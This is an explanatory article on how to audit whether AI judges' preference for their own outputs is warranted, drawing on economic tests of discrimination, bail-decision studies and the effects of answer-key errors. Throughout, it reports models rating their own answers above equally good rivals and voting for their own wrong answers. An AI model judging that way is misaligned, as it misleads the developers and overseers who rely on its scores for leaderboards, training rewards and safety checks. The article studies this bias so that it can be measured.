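# How to tell whether an AI judge's preference for its own outputs is warranted

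## AI judges and the two explanations of favoritism

An AI judge is a language model that compares, scores or approves the outputs of language models. The use of AI judges spread in 2023 because human graders are slow and expensive, and no simple program can grade an open-ended answer such as a travel blog post. The outputs often include the judge's own, which judges tend to favor. Researchers call this tendency self-preference. It is warranted when the quality of the judge's outputs supports it and unwarranted when it goes beyond that, but it's hard to tell at a glance which is the case. Economists have studied a similar question about banks, employers and the police for decades, and an auditor of AI judges can borrow their tests.

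### Three judging formats

In the oldest of the common formats, pairwise choice, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which a user asks for three examples of how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. One chatbot makes the same point about the money supply three times, while the other covers interest rates, inflation and employment. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, prefers the second answer and explains why in a short paragraph. Verdicts often depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two very similar answers and then swapped them, GPT-4 kept its verdict on 65% of the pairs and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, on only 24%. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders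 and count conflicting verdicts as a tie.

In the second format, the judge scores one answer at a time. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instructs the judge to rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, write out its reasoning, and finish with a whole number. A readable explanation of the tides with one wrong fact might get a 6. Scoring requires fewer judgments when there are many models. With twenty models, it takes 20 judgments per question instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. However, scores can miss small differences between two answers, and they may shift when the judge model changes.

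The third format is pass or fail on a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria. If a user has asked for a text without commas, the judge marks the criterion "no commas" as satisfied or not. HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chat assistants, has 5,000 test cases and 48,562 such criteria, which range from factual accuracy to tone. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found self-preference even with such narrow questions. It appeared under all three formats, though it was much more severe in pairwise choices than in the other two.

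### What depends on the verdicts

Leaderboards are the most visible use of AI judges. Developers without human labels also rely on judges to decide which of their own systems is better, and the result can depend heavily on the judge. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges re-judge 4,000 human-judged comparisons between nine systems. They measured how well each judge's ranking of the systems matched the human one, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Self-preference is only one possible reason for this spread, but its effect can be at least as large as many of the gaps between leading models. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference moved models' scores by up to 10 points, and that GPT-5 rated its own performance about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did.

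Developers also use verdicts as training rewards. The model being trained produces answers, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge overrates its own work and the model being trained is the judge itself or a closely related model, that model can drift toward the judge's preferences without getting better at the task, and the next round of judging will reward the drift.

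AI judges also check other models' outputs for errors or unacceptable behavior, either before a person sees them or in place of human review. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) worry in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that a capable but overconfident judge could dismiss better answers from other models and so entrench its own mistakes. A judge that is too lenient toward its own outputs would be particularly unsuited to checking a copy of itself.

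### How researchers noticed self-preference

Zheng and colleagues raised the issue in June 2023, calling it "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology. They compared how often each model won according to AI judges with how often it won according to people. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. The team concluded that it had too little data to tell whether there was a bias.

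Later that year, *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) reported the first systematic study, which tested twenty automatic evaluators on summaries of news articles. The evaluators tended to give their highest scores to summaries from the model they were built on, especially when they had no human-written summary for comparison. They were of an older type that scores a text by how much probability the underlying model assigns to it. Some self-preference is almost inevitable with this method, because a model generates text to which it assigns high probability.

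The chatbots of the time did not score text that way, but the pattern persisted. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) defined self-preference as a model rating its own text higher than text that human annotators consider equally good. They found it when GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 judged summaries, and linked it to the models' ability to recognize their own writing. A few months later, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) measured the bias in eight models and found it especially strong in GPT-4. It proposed instead that judges overrate text that is familiar to them, meaning easy for them to predict, whoever wrote it.

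The effect persists in newer models. Han and Kim report a 2026 analysis in which the team behind Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots, had twelve models judge 1,460 of its comparisons. Most of the models favored their own responses and those of sibling models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges did.

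A better model should win more often, so a judge that usually prefers its own answers is not necessarily biased. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly, its rival answers 60% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, there will be about 36 that only the first model gets right and 6 that only the rival gets right. A flawless judge would pick the first model on 36 of those 42 questions, or 86%, so the first model should choose itself at that rate when it is the judge. The rival should choose itself on only 14% of them, so if it does so on half, it favors itself far too often, even though 50% is lower than 86%.

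In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), GPT-4 graded answers to a set of test questions and gave itself the highest score, 8.99 out of 10, against 7.94 for the runner-up. Human voters also ranked GPT-4 first, so its high score for itself is not enough to show favoritism. GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5-turbo, another OpenAI model, 0.04 points above Claude-v1, while the voters put Claude-v1 clearly ahead. That could be favoritism toward a related model, but the voters judged answers to different questions from the ones GPT-4 graded, and the difference in scores is too small to support a conclusion.

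We can partly check whether two judges track quality without using human labels. If two models judge the same pairs of answers, with one answer from each model, and both track quality, their preferences for their own answers should add up to 1. Panickssery and colleagues found sums above 1, so at least one judge in each pair was departing from quality, but we can't tell which from the sum.

### A bank with two groups of applicants

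Economists have two standard explanations for why a decision-maker treats groups differently. For example, a bank might approve loans for northerners more often than for southerners.

The first explanation is taste-based discrimination, which the economist Gary Becker made central to a 1957 book. The loan officers dislike southerners. They will lend to a northerner who has an 80% chance of repaying, but they require 90% from a southerner. Having two decision thresholds costs the bank money, because it turns away southerners with an 85% chance of repaying while accepting less profitable northerners at 80%. In *Nobel Lecture*, Becker (1993) measured discrimination by the profit a firm gives up to avoid people it dislikes.

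Statistical discrimination needs no dislike. Now the bank has a single threshold of 80% for everybody, but application files are an imperfect guide, and the bank knows that 90% of northerners and 70% of southerners have repaid in the past. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, set out the reasoning, which goes back to a 1972 model by Edmund Phelps. The best estimate for one person is a weighted average:

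estimate = w × (what the file suggests) + (1 − w) × (the group's average)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and is smaller when files are less reliable. If w is one half, and a northerner and a southerner submit identical files that suggest an 80% chance of repayment, the bank estimates 85% for the northerner and 75% for the southerner. It applies the same threshold to both, and only the northerner gets the loan. The southerner may well find this unfair, but the bank is not giving up any profit.

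Phelps took the difference between the groups as given. In 1973, Kenneth Arrow showed how it could arise between groups that start out identical. In his model, employers expect less skill from one group of workers, whose members then have less reason to pay for training and end up less skilled.

To find out what the bank is doing, an outsider can use the benchmark test, which compares how often the bank chooses members of each group, ideally among people of equal quality. Suppose an auditor takes applicants with the same income, savings and credit score, and finds that the bank approves 80 of every 100 northerners and 60 of every 100 southerners. The auditor would treat that gap as evidence of favoritism. But the bank may have seen something relevant that the auditor did not, and Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, name this as the test's main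 weakness. The problem arises in practice. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2021), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, had unusually rich data on American mortgage applications, and found that observable risk factors explained most of the gap in rejections between minority and white applicants. The benchmark test also can't separate the two explanations when group membership itself helps to predict repayment, because the bank with a single threshold also treated identical files differently.

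The outcome test compares repayment rates instead of approval rates. Northerners repay 85 of every 100 loans, and southerners repay 95. If southern borrowers are that much safer, the bank has probably been lending only to exceptionally good ones. Becker considered this the correct procedure and the benchmark studies of mortgage lending a mistake, because a prejudiced bank accepts barely profitable applicants from the favored group whom it would otherwise have refused. His argument is about applicants right at the approval threshold, but auditors usually have only each group's average over all loans, which can differ even when the bank applies the same threshold to both groups. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) demonstrated this problem with police stops.

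### From lending to judging

The parts of the lending problem correspond to parts of the judging problem as follows.

| Lending | Judging |
|---|---|
| The lender | The AI judge |
| An applicant | An answer |
| The applicant's group | Authorship: the judge's own answer or another model's |
| Approval | The judge chooses the answer |
| Repayment | The answer is correct |
| The chance of repayment at which the bank starts to lend | The estimated chance of being the better answer at which the judge starts to choose it |

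A judge with a taste for its own work chooses its own answer on weaker evidence than it would require for a rival's. "Taste" here describes a pattern in the verdicts and implies nothing about feelings. A judge that discriminates statistically applies the same threshold to every answer, but it favors its own in unclear cases because answers of that kind have usually been right. Both kinds of favoritism can occur without the judge being told who wrote each answer, because it can respond to the style instead.

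The same tests apply to AI judges. Zheng and colleagues in effect ran a benchmark test when they compared the win rate GPT-4 gave itself with the one human voters gave it. An outcome test would check whether the judge's choices were correct. Suppose it picks its own answer 60 times and is right 42 times (70%), and picks the rival's 40 times and is right 36 times (90%). Its lower accuracy when it picks itself is a warning sign of favoritism, just as the bank's weaker record on northerners was.

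An auditor of an AI judge can usually grade the answers the judge rejected, whereas a bank's auditor can't find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans. Chen and colleagues graded answers to math problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks by checking each one against a key or running the code. They could then focus on pairs with exactly one correct answer, where it is clear which one the judge should have chosen. Grading essays or medical advice is more debatable, but the auditor still has both answers.

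The other big difference is a disadvantage. A loan officer doesn't fill in the applications, but here the same model produces both the answer and the verdict. Across eleven judges, Chen and colleagues found correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between how accurately a model answered questions and how accurately it judged answers to them. So a model that misunderstands a question is likely to answer it wrongly and then, because of the same misunderstanding, vote for its own wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that such a vote may have nothing to do with who wrote the answer, because the judge might have voted for the same mistake from anybody.

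## Defining what an unbiased judge would do

Before calling a judge biased, an auditor needs a description of an unbiased one. A simple model is enough for most of the tests. The judge reads a question and two answers, its own and a rival's, and estimates the probability R that its own is better. It picks its own answer if R is at least a threshold t, and the rival's otherwise.

The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Picking itself is a mistake with probability 1 − R, and picking the rival is a mistake with probability R. If wrongly picking itself costs a, and wrongly picking the rival costs b, then picking itself is the better bet when

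(1 − R) × a ≤ R × b, or equivalently R ≥ a / (a + b).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If wrongly picking itself were twice as bad as wrongly picking the other, perhaps because the judge is screening a copy of itself for dangerous code, the threshold would be 2/3. Most evaluations have no reason to treat one mistake as worse, so from here on we call a judge unbiased if it uses 0.5.

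A single threshold, t, sets the requirement for both the judge's own answer and the rival's. A judge with t = 0.4 picks its own answer when that answer has at least a 40% chance of being better, but picks the rival's only when it has more than a 60% chance. The two requirements are equal only when t = 0.5.

Nobody can observe R directly. An auditor can often get the vote probability, the chance that the judge votes for a given answer, but that is a different quantity. If R is 0.55 and varies slightly from run to run, the judge might pick itself in 90% of runs without ever putting a 90% chance on its own answer. The model may not compute anything like R, but we only need its verdicts to look as if it did.

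### Three kinds of decision-maker

A threshold of 0.5 isn't enough if R is wrong. R is accurate if, for example, the judge's own answer is better in 70% of the pairs to which it assigns 0.7. This requirement is modest, because even a judge that can't tell the answers apart can meet it by assigning 0.7 to every pair, if it has correctly learned that its own answer is better in 70% of them.

Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, defines bias in terms of accuracy and thresholds. His main example is bail judges, who decide which defendants to release before trial, but the definitions also apply to AI judges. Let G be the author of an answer and S the other information the judge gets from the question and the answers. Let p(G, S) be how often answers with that author and those features are actually the better ones.

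- In accurate statistical discrimination, the judge chooses an answer when p(G, S) ≥ t, with the same t for every author.
- In canonical taste-based discrimination, the judge chooses an answer when p(G, S) ≥ t(G). The predictions are still accurate, but the threshold depends on the author.
- Biased beliefs are the remainder. No choice of S and thresholds would make the verdicts fit accurate predictions.

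Hull counts the last two as bias. His definition of accurate statistical discrimination allows any S, so a bail judge who forgets to ask useful questions is not biased if she predicts accurately from what she did notice. An inattentive AI judge can likewise be bad at its job without being biased. "Biased beliefs" include false stereotypes, but also accurate predictions of the wrong thing, such as which answer readers will enjoy when the task is to find the correct one.

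### How a taste and a false belief produce the same verdicts

These categories describe behavior, which doesn't always reveal its cause. Hull shows this with the same kind of weighted average the bank used for its applicants. Here is a version with an AI judge that passes or fails answers.

Suppose the judge forms an impression of an answer's quality on a scale of 0 to 100, then averages it with the average quality of that author's answers. An answer passes if the result is at least 75. The judge's own answers average 70, so an unbiased judge would pass one of them if its impression was 80 or more, since (80 + 70) / 2 = 75.

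Judge A correctly estimates the average quality of its own answers but favors them, lowering their pass mark from 75 to 70. It passes any that make an impression of 70 or more. Judge B applies the pass mark of 75 to all answers but wrongly takes the average quality of its own to be 80. It also passes any of its own that make an impression of 70 or more, since (70 + 80) / 2 = 75. The two judges agree on every answer, and both are too lenient by the same amount.

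In general, if the impression has weight w, lowering the pass mark by d has the same effect as overestimating the average by d / (1 − w). In the example, that is 5 / 0.5 = 10. A pass mark of 72.5 combined with an assumed average of 75 would also give the same verdicts. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) calls the full set of such combinations an isodiscrimination curve. It shows that data on outcomes can sometimes rule out accurate statistical discrimination, but can't distinguish a taste from a false belief.

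Economists have often overlooked this. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination from ten leading journals, and fewer than 7% tested for false beliefs. They also ran an experiment in which some participants took a quiz and others, acting as employers, offered them wages without seeing their results. The employers offered less to Americans than to Indians, although the Americans had, if anything, done slightly better. When asked for predictions, the employers expected Americans to do much worse, and this mistake explained most of the wage gap. After seeing the real averages, they changed their offers in the right direction. An analyst who assumed the employers' beliefs were accurate would have attributed the gap to a preference for Indian workers.

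Besides asking decision-makers for their beliefs and correcting them, Bohren and colleagues suggest giving them more information of the same kind. Judges A and B show why this can work. If they could see the answers more clearly, so that the impression deserved a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5, an unbiased judge would pass its own answers at an impression of about 75.6. Judge B would pass them at 74.4, because its false average would then have little effect. Judge A would still pass them at 70.

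An AI judge's false belief may concern a single question instead of its work in general, and then more reading may not help. Suppose a model calculates 15% of 80 as 14, makes the same mistake when it judges the answers, and arrives at an R of 0.95 for its own. It would pick its own answer with a threshold of 0.5 or even 0.9. This judge is sincere in the sense that it isn't being lenient, but its verdict is just as wrong as a lenient judge's and looks the same from outside. An answer key could correct this judge, while a judge with a low threshold needs a different threshold or no information about who wrote each answer.

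One such mistake doesn't show that the judge's beliefs are biased in Hull's sense, either, because it takes many verdicts to tell. If R is 0.95 on a hundred pairs, an accurate judge will pick its own output every time and be wrong on about five. If the judge is wrong on, say, twenty, its beliefs are biased.

### Six explanations for the same votes

When a judge often votes for itself, an audit has to separate at least six explanations.

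| Explanation | What happens in the model |
|---|---|
| Better answers | R is high because the judge's answers really are better |
| Accurate use of authorship | R includes a correct adjustment for the author's record |
| A lower bar for itself | R is accurate, but the threshold is below 0.5 |
| False belief in its own answer | R is too high, often because the judge repeats the mistake it made when answering |
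| A liking for familiar style | The judge favors wording it finds easy to predict, whoever wrote it |
| Plain inability to judge | R says little about which answer is better, and votes are close to guesses |

A judge can usually be right when it prefers its own answers and still tend to prefer them when they are wrong. Chen and colleagues looked at math problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still picked that answer 86% of the time. A model that makes few mistakes but repeats them when judging could produce both numbers.

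Inability to judge is easy to mistake for favoritism. A judge that picks at random between two answers will choose its own half the time even when it is wrong, which looks bad if we examine only those cases. Roytburg and colleagues compare such a judge to a student who couldn't solve a problem and has to guess on a multiple-choice version of it.

Style is also hard to separate from authorship, because a model tends to write in its own style. The judges in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* favored familiar text even when neither answer in a pair was their own, so a rival that writes like the judge would get the same advantage.

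Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences and repeated this thirty times. The same models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Since no model had written any of the sentences, a judge couldn't recognize its own phrasing.

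Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Much of this difference reflected quality. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. After adjusting for selection quality and judge strictness, the researchers found a remaining self-preference of 0.18 points. It came from two judges that barely distinguished between selections, giving most of them one of two adjacent scores. Without those two judges, the estimate fell to 0.003.

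The researchers then added labels to selections that a judge had scored about equally. Scores averaged about 4.9 when the label was "your own selection" and 4.5 when it was "another language model". Whether the label was true made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label.

A judge that raises its scores for selections labeled as its own may be holding them to a lower standard, or it may be using authorship as evidence of quality. If its selections are usually better, it has some reason to give one of them the benefit of the doubt. Grok 4.3 didn't have that reason, because it had scored its own selections 0.67 points below the others when it wasn't told whose they were. If it had used that record, the "own" label should have lowered its scores. Grok may prefer its own selections regardless of quality, or it may falsely believe they are better, and we can't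 tell which from the scores alone. We also can't say whether the other judges' adjustments were accurate, because the task has no correct answers.

### Should authorship count as evidence?

Suppose a judge uses authorship accurately, meaning that it applies the same threshold to every author and its adjustment for each author matches that author's record. People disagree about whether the resulting self-preference is warranted.

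The argument in favor is that ignoring useful information leads to worse decisions. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from criminal justice. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a risk estimate that leaves out gender overstates women's risk.

The same can happen with models. In the earlier example of two models with 90% and 60% accuracy, the stronger one had the correct answer in about 86% of the pairs where only one was right. Suppose the stronger model judges 100 such pairs and can't tell from the answers themselves which is correct. If the pairs are otherwise typical and it relies on the two models' track records, it will pick its own answer every time and be right on about 86, compared with about 50 if it ignored which model wrote each answer and guessed.

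However, the judge that relies on records also rejects all 14 of the rival's correct answers because of how the rival did on other questions. If the rival's developers release a version as good as the judge, the verdicts on unclear pairs will stay the same until somebody updates the record, so a leaderboard built on those verdicts would not show the improvement.

The argument from accuracy also requires the adjustment to be the right size, and there is reason to doubt that it is in practice. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the text. Claude's scores for its own text fell by 28 points when the researchers labeled it as Gemini's. Even an accurate judge would react to a false label if it could not detect that the label was false. But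 a 28-point penalty would be accurate only if the two models' usual work differed enough to justify it, which seems unlikely to me.

American law forbids bail judges from discriminating by race, even when race helps to predict misconduct. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, therefore compared white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released, with misconduct defined as missing a court date or getting arrested again. The study covered 595,186 cases in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

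Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. But the city assigned bail judges to cases almost at random, so those working in the same court at the same time saw similar defendants. The researchers looked at misconduct among people released by the most lenient bail judges, and extrapolated to an imaginary one who releases everybody. This gave them an estimated average risk of about 35% for white defendants and 44% for Black defendants. With those averages, they could reweight the release rates to compare defendants with equal potential for misconduct.

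Bail judges released white defendants more often by 6.8 percentage points. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 4.2 points, or 62% of the total, and the researchers count this part as discrimination. That was their most conservative estimate, and two other ways of extrapolating gave 79%.

To find out where the discrimination came from, Arnold and colleagues fitted a threshold model much like the one for AI judges. Among defendants on the borderline of release, the average risk of misconduct was about 65% for white defendants and 58% for Black defendants. So bail judges tolerated more risk from white defendants, because of either a racial preference or a false stereotype. They also discriminated statistically, in that Black defendants' higher average risk counted against individuals who would not have committed misconduct.

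Outcome tests can detect the difference in thresholds, but not accurate statistical discrimination. A bail judge with accurate predictions and one threshold for everyone would pass, even if she detained harmless Black defendants more often than harmless white ones. Similarly, the AI judge with 100 unclear pairs is unbiased by Hull's definition, because its R of 0.86 is accurate and its threshold is 0.5. But if we compare equally good answers, as the bail study compared equally risky defendants, it accepts every correct answer of its own and none of the rival's.

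The record may also be biased. Arnold and colleagues note that measured differences in misconduct could partly reflect heavier policing of Black neighborhoods. Similarly, if a model's record comes from earlier verdicts by the same judge, relying on it would carry any favoritism in those verdicts over to the judging of new answers.

The right standard depends on how the verdict will be used. If the judge is choosing which of two answers to send to a user, being right 86 times instead of 50 is a good reason to use authorship, provided the record is sound. A leaderboard or a training reward is supposed to measure the answers themselves, so extra credit for authorship is unwarranted even when it is statistically accurate. An auditor should choose the standard before running any tests, because when one author's answers are better on average, a judge generally can't both predict accurately with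 a single threshold and accept equally good answers from different authors at equal rates.

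## Choosing the standard of quality

To tell whether a judge picked the better answer, an auditor needs another way of knowing which answer is better. Researchers call this standard the ground truth, but every available kind contains errors, which can raise or lower an estimate of self-preference.

| Ground truth | Cost | What it misses | Effect of its errors on measured self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
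| Checkable answers | Low, once there is a key or a set of tests | Everything except correctness | Random errors exaggerate it in strong models |
| Human ratings | High, especially for experts | Mistakes that the raters can't spot | Disagreement acts like random error, but a shared taste for the judge's style hides bias |
| A panel of other models | Low | Mistakes that models have in common | Relatives of the judge on the panel hide bias |
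| Later real-world results | A long wait | The options nobody chose | Either direction |

### Checkable answers and deciding pairs

For their checkable tasks, Chen and colleagues used 500 problems from the MATH collection, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects from MMLU, and a set of short programming tasks. Once someone has written the answer key or the tests, grading takes almost no effort and doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

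The researchers measured the judges' accuracy only on pairs in which exactly one answer is correct. If both are correct, the judge can only choose by style, and if both are wrong, neither choice is accurate.

This keeps the results clear but discards a lot of data. If the two models from earlier, with 90% and 60% accuracy and unrelated mistakes, answer 100 questions, both will be right about 54 times and both wrong about 4 times, so about 58 pairs drop out. If both models were 95% accurate, about 90 pairs would drop out. Pairs in which a strong judge is wrong and its rival is right are even rarer. Roytburg and colleagues had only 20 examples of Qwen2.5-72B getting a math problem wrong.

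A judge can also favor itself on the discarded pairs. Suppose the stronger of the two models judges all 100 pairs. It makes no mistakes on the 42 deciding pairs, but always picks itself when both answers are right. If it splits the four remaining pairs evenly, it awards itself 92 wins, compared with 65 if it had also split the 54 pairs with two right answers. A study of the deciding pairs would find no bias, but a leaderboard based on all 100 could be off by 27 points. The fair number may be higher than 65, because one correct answer can be clearer than another, which an answer key doesn't measure.

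A response with a correct final answer isn't necessarily good, since it can reach that answer through faulty reasoning. A clear, useful explanation can also end with a slip in the last line. If the judge is told to choose the better response overall but the answer key covers only the last line, a vote for the clear explanation counts as a mistake even though the judge followed its instructions.

The same mismatch affects tests of judges. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels among 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. In one part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, an answer is labeled best if a program confirms that it obeys a specific instruction. The audit flagged 21% of those labels as suspect. A common problem with such rules is that the "best" answer follows the letter of the request while a rejected answer better serves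 the request's purpose. An auditor who uses checkable answers should therefore tell the judge to decide on correctness alone.

It is also unclear how far results from checkable tasks apply to other work. Chen and colleagues expect the same patterns in open-ended tasks, since the likely causes are the same and even a persuasive essay contains factual claims. But the size of the effect may differ. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found especially strong self-preference on themes such as communication and emergency referrals, and comparatively little on whether an output followed instructions, which is easier to verify. Tests on math problems may therefore understate a judge's bias when it evaluates medical advice.

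### Errors in answer keys

One question in SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, describes 14 bags holding 28 cookies in total and asks how many bags of cookies there are. The official answer was 2. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found this mistake while rechecking samples from fifteen popular test sets. They gave each question to several leading models, then inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the official one. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, had errors, as did up to 30% in reading comprehension sets. In most of the test sets, such errors accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. These errors are a problem for studies of self-preference, which depend on the cases where a strong model appears to have failed.

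Estimates of error rates depend on what people count as an error and how hard they look. *KisMATH* (2025) found 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 GSM8K problems, or 2%. For MMLU, *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an error rate of about 6.7%, concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. The worst recent case is a pair of test sets for translating English into formal logic, where *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42% of the items it examined. Correcting them raised the measured accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 percentage points.

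Land and Bikel searched for errors on a larger scale by having 114 models answer the questions and estimating each model's general ability. More capable models normally agree with the answer key more often, so the researchers flagged labels where agreement fell as ability rose. They flagged less than 1% of the questions in a multiple-choice version of MATH, but 14% of the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, a test for AI judges. In RM-Bench, which also tests judges, they flagged 10–12% of the code comparisons and 32% of the hardest chat comparisons. Many RM-Bench questions compare a deliberately terse answer, labeled as better, with a detailed one that has planted errors. The terse answer can contain so little that the detailed one is still more useful. A flag is only a reason to recheck a label, since strong models sometimes make the same tempting mistake.

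Grading can go wrong even when every reference answer is correct. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) used a small model, GPT-4o mini, to mark solutions from three math test sets against reference answers. Human graders disagreed with 5–9% of its marks.

A wrong answer key can easily produce false evidence of bias. Suppose the correct option is C but the key lists B. A strong judge answers C, and its weaker rival guesses B. The key marks only the rival correct, so when the judge rightly votes for C, it appears to favor its own mistake. Contradictory questions have a similar effect. In one GSM8K problem, a farmer has ten cattle stalls in the first sentence and twenty in the next. A model that chooses one reading when it answers will probably choose the same one when it judges.

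Flawed questions may also be more common among deciding pairs than in the whole test, because models tend to disagree about them. For example, a test of 1,000 questions might include 20 flawed ones. If two models' grades differ on 10% of the sound questions and half of the flawed ones, there will be 98 sound deciding pairs and 10 flawed ones. Flawed questions would then make up about 9% of the deciding pairs, compared with 2% of the whole test.

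### A perfect judge with imperfect labels

The numbers in this example are invented, and the arithmetic is our own. An unbiased judge picks the correct answer in every deciding pair, but an auditor checks it against labels of which 10% have been flipped at random. The auditor is measuring the harmful self-preference rate: of the deciding pairs where the judge's own answer is wrong, the share in which it still picks that answer. The true rate is zero. The table shows what the auditor would measure over 100 deciding pairs, for a strong model and for one evenly matched with its rival.

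| | Strong model | Evenly matched model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which its own answer is truly right | 90 | 50 |
| Right answers of its own with a "wrong" label | 9 | 5 |
| Wrong answers of its own with a "wrong" label | 9 | 45 |
| All its answers with a "wrong" label | 18 | 50 |
| Votes for itself among these | 9 | 5 |
| Measured harmful self-preference rate | 50% | 10% |

Both judges are perfect, yet the strong one looks five times as biased. It has so few real mistakes that the false ones make up half of the total. If a is the share of deciding pairs in which the judge's own answer is right, and e is the share of flipped labels, the measured rate for a perfect judge is

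a × e / (a × e + (1 − a) × (1 − e)).

The rate reaches 50% when the labels are wrong as often as the judge's own answers are. For a model that is right in 99% of deciding pairs, a label error rate of 1% is enough. Label noise also distorts win-rate comparisons, though less severely. The strong model should win 90% of the pairs but would win only 82% according to the labels.

Label errors could explain some published findings of harmful self-preference. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge its math answers against those of the tiny Llama-3.2-1B, it picked itself in every deciding pair where only Llama's answer matched the key, a harmful self-preference rate of 100%. But those votes were only 1.4% of all its votes for itself in deciding pairs. A few label errors could explain them, although the MATH labels are fairly clean and a wrong key only helps Llama if Llama gave the same wrong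 answer. Against the much stronger GPT-4o, Qwen's rate was lower, at 53%, but the harmful votes made up 13% of its votes for itself. Label errors are a much less plausible explanation for that many, so the lower rate is better evidence of a real problem.

The simplest remedy is to recheck by hand every pair in which the judge's own answer is labeled "wrong". The checker shouldn't know which answer is the judge's. For the strong model in the example, this means checking 18 pairs, and correcting the nine false labels would bring the measured rate to zero. With only 20 examples, as for Qwen2.5-72B on math, this is not much work.

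Label errors aren't always random. If a judge has seen a test's labels in training, it may have learned the wrong ones too. Those mistakes will then be counted as correct, which hides any favoritism toward them. Land and Bikel found a possible case of this. A model trained to score answers agreed with 78% of the labels they had flagged, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the test data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks.

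### Human ratings

A travel plan or a message of condolence has no answer key, so the obvious standard is human judgment, but people often disagree. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated open-ended business advice, and the average correlation between two experts' rankings was only 0.158, close to no relation. This was partly because they gave nearly everything high marks, which left little to rank. By contrast, nine people rated 300 responses in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), and the average correlation between their ratings was 0.967.

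Most tasks probably fall in between. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts rated emotional support from chatbots. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.80 on how soothing the responses were and 0.69 on how well the responses helped users see their situation differently. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026), three experts per field compared pairs of responses, which is closer to how most self-preference studies work, and their agreement was only moderate.

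Using more raters makes the average score more reliable, but it costs more. If two raters' scores have a correlation of r, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters as k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r). For the business experts, whose correlation was 0.158, the reliability is roughly 0.75 with all sixteen. With only one of them, it would be 0.158, and the study would have had almost no ground truth.

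Averaging also complicates comparisons between people and models. In the business study, the AI judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.715 with the experts' average, while individual experts' ratings had a correlation of only 0.158 with each other. This gap doesn't show that the judge rates better than the experts, because an average is much less noisy than the single opinions the experts were compared with.

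Cheaper raters may apply a different standard than experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowdworkers agreed with experts less than experts agreed with each other, by 0.17 on the same kind of scale. Whether a judge looks biased could therefore depend on which group's ratings it is compared with.

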